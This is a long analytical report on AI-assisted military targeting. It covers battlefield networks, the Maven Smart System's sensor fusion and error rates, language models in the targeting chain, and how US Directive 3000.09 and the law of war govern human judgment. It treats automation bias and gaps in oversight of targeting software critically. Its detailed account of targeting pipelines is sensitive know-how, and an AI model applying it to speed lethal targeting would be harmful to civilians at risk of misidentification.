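Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, can cause either kind of failure. Radios can resist it by hopping between frequencies or using narrow beams. Molinari expects a network of thousands of connected devices to be hard to jam. This is plausible if data can take many routes, but a brigade with three masts has few. Under moderate jamming, the equipment may keep video moving by lowering its quality. The derrick then becomes a smudge, but the program may still label the vehicle a launcher.

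Every transmission can also reveal where the sender is. In Ukraine, even very small signals have led to attacks on units within minutes, Lawrence reports. The "less than an hour" needed to move a mast at Nellis looks slow by comparison. Rondeau argued in GovCon Wire's *Pentagon’s Dr. Tom Rondeau on 2 Recent, Modern 5G Moves at DOD* that 5G could be more covert than other systems because it can use a wider range of frequencies, including very high ones. Signals at those very high frequencies fade quickly, which makes them harder to detect from far away but also means the unit needs more masts. Clark was studying another approach, hiding military traffic among civilian 5G signals, but an enemy that can't tell the two apart may jam or bomb both.

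An enemy might also get inside the equipment and copy, block or change data. Altered data is the worst case for a reviewer, since a false position looks exactly like a true one. The Pentagon requires 5G suppliers to meet security rules, including the ban on buying from certain Chinese manufacturers in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It also had researchers compile known methods of attacking 5G networks. But the DoD Inspector General looked for five management elements in the Pentagon's plan for understanding such threats, including a way to evaluate progress, and found none of them. *The U.S. Mobile Network Industrial Base* (Ellison, 2026) recommends that the Pentagon partner with US technology companies, carriers and component makers to build 6G. More American suppliers would reduce the dependence on foreign ones, but American equipment can also have flaws.

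Data can go missing without any enemy action. At a large Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, some of the new command system's hardware struggled in the heat. Suppose the drone watching the road north of the village loses its link for the same reason. The map would show no vehicles on that road, just as it would if the drone were working and the road were empty. If the software also leaves the last known symbols in place, the map may still show the officer a launcher that drove off ten minutes ago. Designers can show the age of each report and shade the areas that no sensor is watching, but both clutter the map, and a commander in a hurry may prefer a map without them.

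A connected force also spreads its mistakes. Molinari imagines aircraft sending the targets they see directly to the nearest ground units. If one aircraft mislabels the drilling rig as a launcher, every unit nearby soon has the same error on its map.

### Moving decisions down the chain

Supporters of these networks expect them to change who makes decisions. Clark told Defence and Security that real-time information would let field commanders act without waiting for "a senior commander in a distant headquarters". Field commanders would decide faster and be harder for an enemy to predict, and they could keep operating if the link to headquarters failed. A local commander may also know the area better, and may remember the drilling rig from passing the orchard the day before.

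But the junior leader takes over the decision without the lawyer, weapons specialist and other staff who used to help. Clark found in his work for the Pentagon that junior leaders "get overwhelmed with the pace of decision making" when they have no staff or headquarters. He proposes giving them decision-support software that shows which courses of action are best. This may well help a lieutenant, who then relies on the software for the options and has nobody nearby to question them. Lieutenants who use the same program may also all make the same mistake.

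Driscoll also hoped that wider access to information would reduce the number of people needed in an air operations centre. The people no longer needed may include some who noticed when a report was old, as well as some who only passed messages along.

The network could instead bring the specialists to the junior leader, with a lawyer joining by video from another continent. This would preserve much of the present check while the link holds, but it would fail when jamming cuts off headquarters, which is the situation supporters use to justify delegation. The same technology can also move decisions up the chain of command, because a general who can watch a lieutenant's video can overrule the lieutenant. Whether decisions move up or down therefore depends on commanders' orders, which could set different limits for when the link is down. For example, a lieutenant who has lost contact might have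 authority to fire on a launcher that is preparing to fire but not on a parked vehicle near a village.

Headquarters would still need a way to find out afterwards what happened. The server in the truck could store the image, the label and the time of each approval until the link returns. Otherwise the only account of the strike may come from the person who approved it.

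## The Maven Smart System and how it fuses sensor data

Once an image has crossed the network, software turns it into a symbol on a map that an officer can act on. The US military increasingly uses the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir, to do this. It combines pictures, radar and intercepted signals, marks possible targets and suggests how to strike them. Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. It can make an identification much more reliable, but if the sources could all be making the same mistake, it may only make the identification look more reliable.

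### From drone video to 100,000 users

In April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up a team of six to bring modern image recognition into military intelligence, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The team, led by Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, became known as Project Maven. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Cukor also knew what combining records could reveal. Lawfare recounts that he had helped introduce Palantir's software in Afghanistan in 2011, and that it once showed US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times.

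Google worked on Project Maven until 2018, when it left after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. From 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how soldiers and programmers revised the software in 90-day cycles, with at least 21 companies taking part. "Maven" still refers to the wider program, which includes the image-recognition models. The Smart System is the platform on which people see and use the results.

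The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System in May 2024, worth up to $480 million. A year later, it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). He also put the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of the system. In November, the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

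The Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and Poland signed a contract for the software in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Secure computing power is in short supply because the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

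### One vehicle from sensor to approval

Suppose the drone from the earlier example first sees the long vehicle on the road, before the vehicle reaches the orchard. Probasco left out the technical details because the military still uses the system, so the description below of matching and combining sensor data follows general sensor-fusion practice.

The platform first *ingests* the data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which takes the figure from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. These sources use different formats, so the software has to give every item a comparable time and position. A wrong time stamp can put a correct sighting in the wrong place.

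An image-recognition model then *detects* objects by searching each frame for shapes like those in its training pictures and scoring the possible labels. The long vehicle might score 0.55 for "launcher" and 0.40 for "drilling rig". A yellow box appears around the vehicle on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label.

Next, the software matches detections that belong to the same vehicle and joins them into one track. Twenty seconds after the drone takes its picture, a radar detects something 200 metres up the road. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers about 330 metres in that time, so both detections could be of the same vehicle. The match is easy if the road is otherwise empty, but with five trucks on it, the software has to rely on direction, speed and size. It may show one launcher as two symbols, or merge two vehicles into one and wrongly attach evidence about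 another truck to a drilling rig.

The software then *combines* all the data attached to the track. A military radio signal from within half a kilometre makes it more likely that the vehicle is a launcher, but only if the signal came from that vehicle and not another one nearby.

Users can ask the platform for lists of candidate targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A high rank means that the target would matter if its label were correct. The rank is not evidence that the label is correct, although an officer reading down a list could easily take first place as a sign of certainty.

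To propose a weapon, the software compares the aircraft and rocket units within reach on time to strike, distance and fuel, and recommends a ranking. It then presents the target and the options for approval, and the request goes up the chain of command. A user can order the strike and watch the result in the same platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

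A former senior defence official, speaking to DefenseScoop, distinguished between a platform that generates targets for people to review and one on which staff do the targeting itself, and called a move to the second kind "a big deal". A person may still approve each strike on either kind. But if the label, the weapon and the order are all on one screen, staff have less need to look elsewhere before approving.

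### How much a second source adds

A sensor that classifies 90% of vehicles correctly can still flag far more harmless vehicles than hostile ones if hostile vehicles are rare. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 1 in 100 is hostile, so 100 are hostile and 9,900 are harmless. If the sensor flags 90% of the hostile vehicles and 10% of the harmless ones, it flags 90 hostile vehicles and 990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the 1,080 flagged vehicles are hostile.

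Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first's, examines the 1,080 flagged vehicles. It flags 81 of the 90 hostile vehicles and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so 45% of the 180 vehicles with two flags are hostile. By Bayes' rule, each independent flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by 0.9/0.1 = 9, from 1:99 to 9:99 and then to 81:99. A third independent flag would raise the probability to 88%.

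But if the second source only repeats what the first reported, all 1,080 vehicles get a second flag. Each vehicle still has an 8% chance of being hostile, even though the screen shows two confirmations.

| Evidence about a vehicle | Hostile | Harmless | Chance it is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One flag | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Two independent flags | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Two flags, the second always a copy | 90 | 990 | 8% |
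| Two flags, the second a copy half the time | 86 | 545 | 14% |
| One flag, then an independent sensor that does not flag | 9 | 891 | 1% |

A second source loses most of its value even if it only partly copies the first. If it repeats the first on half the vehicles and judges the rest independently, a vehicle flagged by both has only a 14% chance of being a real target. So it isn't enough for two sources to be somewhat different.

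A sensor that looks and finds nothing matters as much as one that flags. In the last row of the table, one sensor that finds nothing cancels the first flag and returns the chance to 1%. A map that counts only confirmations would lead an officer to badly overestimate that chance.

Sources can share an error even when they do not all come from one drone detection. Two programs trained on the same pictures may both mistake a derrick for a missile tube. An analyst who is looking for a launcher because of the first report may mistakenly see one. Out-of-date records can also spread from one database to another, and a preliminary US assessment pointed to out-of-date records after the Minab school strike of 28 February 2026.

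The multiplication by 9 is valid only when the sources are independent. The targeting study in Crifasi's Modern War Institute article also rejected the naive Bayes method because it assumes that all inputs are independent, including a vehicle's speed, altitude and heading, which usually vary together. Engineers can allow for shared errors by having the system record each report's original source, so that it counts two reports of one image as one. They can also look for sources that fail in different ways. Netting that hides the rig from a camera may not hide it from radar, and neither sensor's errors affect the report of a villager who watched it arrive.

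Replacing several older systems with a single platform may also remove some accidental checks. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Stanley put the number of systems replaced at "six, eight, ten". Moving detections between those systems by hand was slow and caused mistakes, but someone with two databases open could notice that they disagreed.

### What language models added

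In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to classified networks. Unlike image-recognition models, which find objects in pictures, language models can answer written questions about almost anything they are given, so Maven users could now type a question about the battlefield instead of searching the map. CSIS lists tools for analysing uploaded documents, building assistants and creating small programs without writing code. One lower-risk use is helping staff work out what intelligence the rules allow them to share with allies.

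Other uses bear more directly on choosing targets. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts work out what an enemy intends. Klare writes that the combined system could review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. Claude also drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

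This text adds no evidence about what is in the orchard. If the image model has labelled the rig a launcher, a language model can write a fluent summary of why the vehicle fits the enemy's habits and a sound argument that launchers are lawful targets. The officer then has a label, a summary and a legal opinion that all depend on one detection. This repeats the problem of the copied flag in a form that is harder to recognise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. A mistake in a well-written paragraph is harder to see than a smear in an image.

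The same models could help a reviewer if staff used them differently. An officer could ask which sensors had covered the orchard without finding a launcher, how old the oldest record was, and what else the vehicle might be. The answers would be useful only if the platform had kept that information.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, after a dispute over limits on its use. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story, reported the change in October. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said that all the Maven work had moved to other models months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar,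 told CBS that the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). These claims come from a customer and a supplier, and none of them covers how often each model's summaries are wrong. Staff who had learned where Claude tended to make mistakes must now learn the same about its replacements.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

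The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, showed that it could match the performance of the US cell for urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. Many regard the Iraq cell, which had the support of more than 2,000 people, as the most efficient in US history.

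Probasco studied how the Army and its contractors built the software, and her team relied on interviews and observation of one development exercise in June 2023. She compares the two cells' efficiency, which is also how the corps's commander judged progress, but gives no rate of false identifications or estimate of civilian harm for either. The corps was also firing at practice targets in exercises, whereas the Iraq cell was fighting a war.

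The two staff numbers may also count different things. The 20 were members of the cell, and they relied on engineers from many companies, some of whom worked beside the soldiers. The saving is probably still large, because much of the older work was moving data around. Kahn and colleagues cite the study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco's factor of 100 refers to staff, at equal performance.

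General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne told MeriTalk (2024) that Scarlet Dragon began as a way to find possible targets with AI and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire. By August 2024, passing a target this way took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET. An anonymous intelligence official told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. These figures all describe output and don't show how long anyone spent looking at an image.

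Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 shared them equally, each person would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Probasco counts dismissing a target as a decision, and people can dismiss many targets in a few seconds each. That would leave more time for doubtful targets, but hardly enough to request another image and wait for it.

### How often the software was right

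In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven's accuracy, which Livingstone summarises. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but it supports this with accounts of speed and wider use rather than a new accuracy rate.

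A single accuracy rate also doesn't show which errors the software makes. Among the 10,000 vehicles above, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time but miss every launcher. A reviewer needs separate rates of missed targets and false alarms for the day's conditions.

Even with the old figures, accuracy depends heavily on how people and software work together. Suppose the software is right 60% of the time, an analyst is right 84% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the analyst identifies each object before seeing the software's label, both will be wrong about 6 times in 100 (0.40 × 0.16), and most other mistakes will show up as disagreements that somebody can investigate. If the analyst sees the label first and always accepts it, the pair will be wrong 40 times in 100, compared with 16 for the analyst working alone.

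Better software would make fewer errors, but users may catch fewer of those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Bad weather weakens both detection and fusion. Low cloud or dust can obscure the drone's and the satellite's images at the same time, making each camera's detections less reliable and their errors more alike. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed the algorithms perform worse when the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve them. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. This is good evidence that users can reject the software's recommendations, but they were reacting to a general decline, which is easier to notice than one wrong label on a clear day.

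### What the reviewer sees and does not see

The public knows only part of what appears on a Maven screen. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user sees a box around the target and a comparison of the available weapons by time, distance and fuel. This comparison helps the user choose how to strike. A reviewer judging whether to strike at all would want to know the software's confidence level, the age of its sources and which other explanations it evaluated.

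A detection's confidence score may not be the probability that the detection is correct. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%. General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The military can test such scores by collecting 100 detections with a score of 0.9 and counting how many were correct. If only 25 were, an officer would be better off without the score. Even a score that passes this test can mislead if the test data had equal numbers of launchers and trucks but the real road has a hundred trucks for every launcher.

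Dates are hard to display because a fused symbol has several. The drone may have updated the vehicle's position ten seconds ago, while the record that lists the orchard as a missile site is eight years old. A symbol marked "updated 10 seconds ago" would be accurate about the position but misleading about the identity. The screen would need to show at least two dates, one for the object's position and one for the evidence of its identity.

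The software also discards alternatives at almost every step. The detection model scored "drilling rig" at 0.40, a strong second, but the analyst sees only a yellow box labelled "launcher". The matching program may have nearly assigned the radio signal to another truck. Showing the runner-up label would take one line of text and give the analyst something specific to check, such as whether the long shape is a derrick. Showing every rejected match would overwhelm the reviewer, so a sensible compromise might be to show alternatives only when the scores are close.

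The Maven Smart System can also restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or security clearance, which let NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. As a result, the person who can refuse a strike may not be allowed to see the report that would give a reason to refuse it. If the display showed that some evidence was hidden, that person could at least ask someone who can see it.

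Training could make up for part of this. The Army is developing a standard eight-hour course for operators because units are receiving the software so quickly, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (2026). That is probably enough time to learn the controls, but operators also need to practice recognizing when two apparent confirmations are really the same one, using example cases and an instructor who knows the right answer.

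### The case that fusion frees people for judgment

Supporters argue that targeting made very little use of human judgment before Maven. Cukor recalled in a March 2026 interview that analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. Some had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. The amount of data also makes it unrealistic to go back to relying on people alone to search it. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Probasco adds that the manual process was also prone to errors, from collecting the data to granting permission to fire.

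This is a strong case for letting software gather and sort. CSIS goes further and says that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing rigour or the quality of judgment, because people can still validate the labels. But Klare quotes an interview in which Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality".

Cukor's percentages allow a rough test of both views. In a ten-hour shift, the 3% spent on analysis is 18 minutes. Suppose an analyst used to handle one target per shift, and the software cuts the gathering to half the shift, leaving 300 minutes for analysis. If the unit now handles ten times as many targets, each one gets 30 minutes, and the supporters are right that people have more time to think. If it handles fifty times as many, which the intelligence official's two speed-ups would allow when multiplied together, each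 gets six minutes, a third of what it got before. Stanley cited 13,000 targets struck in 38 days when he praised the system in September 2026.

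## US Directive 3000.09 and the duty of human judgment

No public US rule sets a minimum time that an officer must spend on a target. The closest is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive governs weapons, and most software that recommends targets is not a weapon. The law of war still binds an officer who uses such software, even if the software has already checked the target.

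### What the Pentagon requires of its weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls this version the first major update.

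Directive 3000.09 covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent to hit a vehicle the operator has selected is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to hit any launcher it finds in a valley is autonomous.

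Developers must test both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, against an adversary that adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Its screens must show trained operators what the system is doing and which actions they must perform themselves. The military services must certify that their operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and they must keep testing the software as it changes.

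Three top officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

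Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision are also exempt, as are some that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. The duty of human judgment still applies under a waiver, but the reviewing officials do not check whether the weapon meets it.

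The Department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so it does not aim for zero errors. It adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

### What is "appropriate", and when must a person judge?

The Department does not define "appropriate". According to the US government, as cited by the Congressional Research Service, the word is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. On this reading, people must be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not need to control it by hand.

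There is a good argument for flexibility. A ship's crew may have 30 seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, too little time to study each one, while a staff planning to bomb a building may have weeks. A single rule strict enough for the bombing would leave the ship undefended. But this argument supports setting different standards for different situations, not leaving the standard undefined. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the phrase recognises the value of human judgment, but criticises the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up an ambiguity dating from 2012.

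Whether a person must judge each target depends on the type of weapon. With a semi-autonomous weapon, by definition, an operator selects every target or specific group of targets. With an autonomous weapon, the commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to send it, for how long and against what. Suppose a commander studies a valley, confirms that nobody is drilling there this week, and releases a weapon for two hours to hunt launchers. That could satisfy the directive, even though no person sees the vehicles it attacks.

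The wording also puts the duty mainly on designers. Weapons must "allow" people to exercise judgment, and a weapon can meet that requirement even if nobody exercises any. A separate paragraph requires those who authorise or operate the weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, but again "appropriate" is undefined. An officer who approves 50 targets without looking at any of them may be careless, but the weapon could still meet the design rule.

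Orders can determine which category a weapon falls into, as with the Patriot's two modes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

### Judgment and control

Many governments and campaigners prefer another standard, "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase from 2013. Supporters of the standard usually mean that the person using a weapon understands how it works, knows enough about the situation, can intervene in time and is accountable for the result. Forty-two states backed the phrase in a joint statement to a UN expert group in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Britain's defence ministry combines the two approaches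 by saying that meaningful human control is achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles are closer to the American wording.

The two phrases can lead to opposite conclusions. The commander who studied the valley exercised judgment but gave up control at launch if nobody can recall the weapon. An officer who clicks "approve" every 20 seconds has control in a narrow sense, because nothing fires without the click, but exercises very little judgment. Supporters of meaningful control would reject the officer's case too, because the officer doesn't know enough about the situation. They would also worry about the commander's case, because a family might drive into the valley after the commander last looked.

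American officials have resisted the word "control" because it could suggest steering by hand, and an automatic system may sometimes be more accurate than a person. That is a fair objection to the word, but a weaker one to the conditions its supporters attach to it. Those conditions are more useful than the adjectives in "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an inspector could at least ask whether an operator knew how old the evidence was.

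### Software outside the directive

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On the ordinary reading, this exclusion covers a program that finds vehicles in drone video, ranks them and proposes a strike.

Directive 3000.09 covers some targeting software. The Department of Defense counts identifying, cueing and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so a recognition program built into an armed drone must meet the directive's testing and interface rules. The same program probably doesn't have to meet them if it runs on a server that feeds the Maven Smart System, even if its output leads to the same strike by the same drone.

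The Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system includes related equipment, so a lawyer could argue that a platform that staff use to select targets and order attacks is part of one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would settle the question by treating the software that links the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right, with doctrine and training to match.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply to decision-support software. They call for testing, auditable methods and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't require three senior officials to approve each program before it enters service.

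### Two systems with the same error rate

Two hypothetical systems use the same recognition program. Of every 100 vehicles the program identifies as launchers, 10 are something else. The first system is an autonomous weapon that fires on every vehicle identified as a launcher. The second sends each identification to an officer, who has one minute to approve or refuse a strike.

If the first system attacks 100 vehicles, it makes 10 wrong strikes. If the officer using the second system notices two of the 10 mistakes and refuses no correct targets, eight wrong strikes remain. Only the first system would need senior approval under the directive.

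Now suppose that the second system handles 500 vehicles while the first handles 100, because it can send its proposals to any aircraft within reach. The program makes 50 mistakes, the officer catches 10, and 40 wrong strikes follow. To keep the number down to 10, the officer would have to catch 40 of the 50. In general, if the second system handles *k* times as many vehicles, the officer must catch more than a share of

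*1 − 1/k*

of the errors for it to cause fewer wrong strikes than the autonomous weapon. At twice the volume this share is half, and at five times it is 80%. The second system also hits far more real launchers, so this doesn't make it the worse choice overall. But it undermines the idea that a system needs less scrutiny simply because a person approves each strike.

Errors by the two systems might also be classified differently afterwards. The Department defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". If the autonomous weapon destroys a drilling rig, that is clearly an unintended engagement. With the other system, however, an officer chose the vehicle and meant to hit it. The officer could be said to have intended to hit a launcher, but an investigator who relied on the definition might still record the first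 case as a system failure and the second as an officer's mistake, although the same program misread the same picture in both.

There are reasons to treat autonomous weapons more strictly. An autonomous weapon can repeat an error before anyone notices, whereas the officer might stop after the first report of a destroyed rig. The officer's proposals may also be reviewed by lawyers and checked against a no-strike list. If three senior officials had to review every update to software with 100,000 users, useful corrections would be delayed for months. Treating targeting software like a semi-autonomous weapon would be more practical. Such weapons need no senior review but must pass the tests and have an understandable interface. The Pentagon could then measure how many errors officers catch in the time they actually have.

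### The duties that stay with the commander

The law of war applies whether or not software counts as a weapon. Its main rules on attacks appear in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of the same duties, which fall on the people who plan and decide on attacks.

*Distinction* means attacking only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. The commander needs good grounds to believe that the vehicle in the orchard is a launcher. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A yellow box on a screen is information, but how much weight a commander should give it depends on how often such boxes are wrong.

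*Proportionality*, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, requires a value judgment. Software can estimate that a strike on a missile launcher would probably kill two villagers, but it cannot calculate whether destroying the launcher that day is worth their deaths, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. Someone could program an exchange rate between the two, but that person would be making the value judgment in advance, without knowing about this village.

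*Feasible precautions* are steps that are practically possible in the circumstances. Those planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians. For the orchard, this could mean asking for a picture from another angle, using a smaller weapon or waiting until the bus has left.

A commander may rely on software, as commanders rely on scouts. The law judges the decision on the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not automatically a violation. But a commander who accepts a scout's report should know whether the scout could see what he reported on, and one who accepts a program's label needs a comparable reason to trust it. If the commander had been warned that the program fails in dust, for example, its label alone would not be enough to justify a decision made during a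 dust storm.

### Whether faster advice weakens these duties

Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, specialists in international law, argue in *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024) that AI decision support can erode precautions even when a person formally makes every decision. Militaries adopt the software to find more targets in less time, which leaves less time to verify each target and weigh the harm an attack would cause. Time pressure may also worsen automation bias. The commander then completes the legal steps with much less thought than they require.

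The counterargument is that commanders have always made these judgments with poor information, and that better information helps them comply. Software might find the second picture of the orchard or detect that a clinic has opened nearby. President Trump stated in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants strict limits on autonomous weapons, has also accepted that such tools may support better decisions.

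The two positions are compatible, because one is mainly about what the software could do and the other about what militaries buy it for. The legal standard depends heavily on what is "feasible." If software lets a lawyer check nearby buildings in two minutes instead of an hour, a check that used to be impractical becomes feasible, and the commander should make it. Better tools therefore raise the legal standard, and a staff that uses the saved time for more targets may fail to meet it.

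The reason for the hurry also matters. A launcher that is about to fire leaves little time for verification, and the law allows for that. A target quota set by the commander's own headquarters is a weaker excuse for rushing. Bo and Dorsey's argument is strongest for self-imposed deadlines and weakest for urgent defence, where the alternative to a quick check may be no check at all.

### The ordered rewrite and the bills in Congress

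Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The White House requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. This definition does not require anyone to approve individual targets, and the words "human judgment" do not appear in the memorandum.

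Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a fast rewrite. In his letter, Gallego (2026) worried that it could lead to quicker fielding, compressed testing, and less ability for commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

Congress could take part of the decision away from the Pentagon by writing the standard into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive only requires designs that allow it. The provisions cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they could apply to some software that the directive leaves out.

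The committee did not define "appropriate" either, but it listed requirements. Operators must be able to supervise and stop the systems, take manual control through a fail-safe, and see adequate monitoring data. The systems must also record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records and reports would help most with automation bias, because investigators could compare what the software recommended with what the officer saw and did. The testing office that would enforce much of this faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

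Part of the text came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision's wording is about responsibility, which a commander can bear without having examined the target. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's moves but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

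The House committee's less detailed version told the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, the Arms Control Association reports. The defence bill was still before Congress on 8 December 2026, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Until a president signs such a rule into law, the duty of human judgment in weapon design remains a policy that the Pentagon can change on its own.

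### International texts that name automation bias

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agreed that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, but it isn't binding, and it includes no test of whether the training works.

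The 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons also lists automation bias among the problems that states should take measures to reduce. The group's mandate covers only weapons that select and engage targets, so if the draft became a treaty, a program that only proposes targets could still fall outside it, just as it falls outside the US directive.

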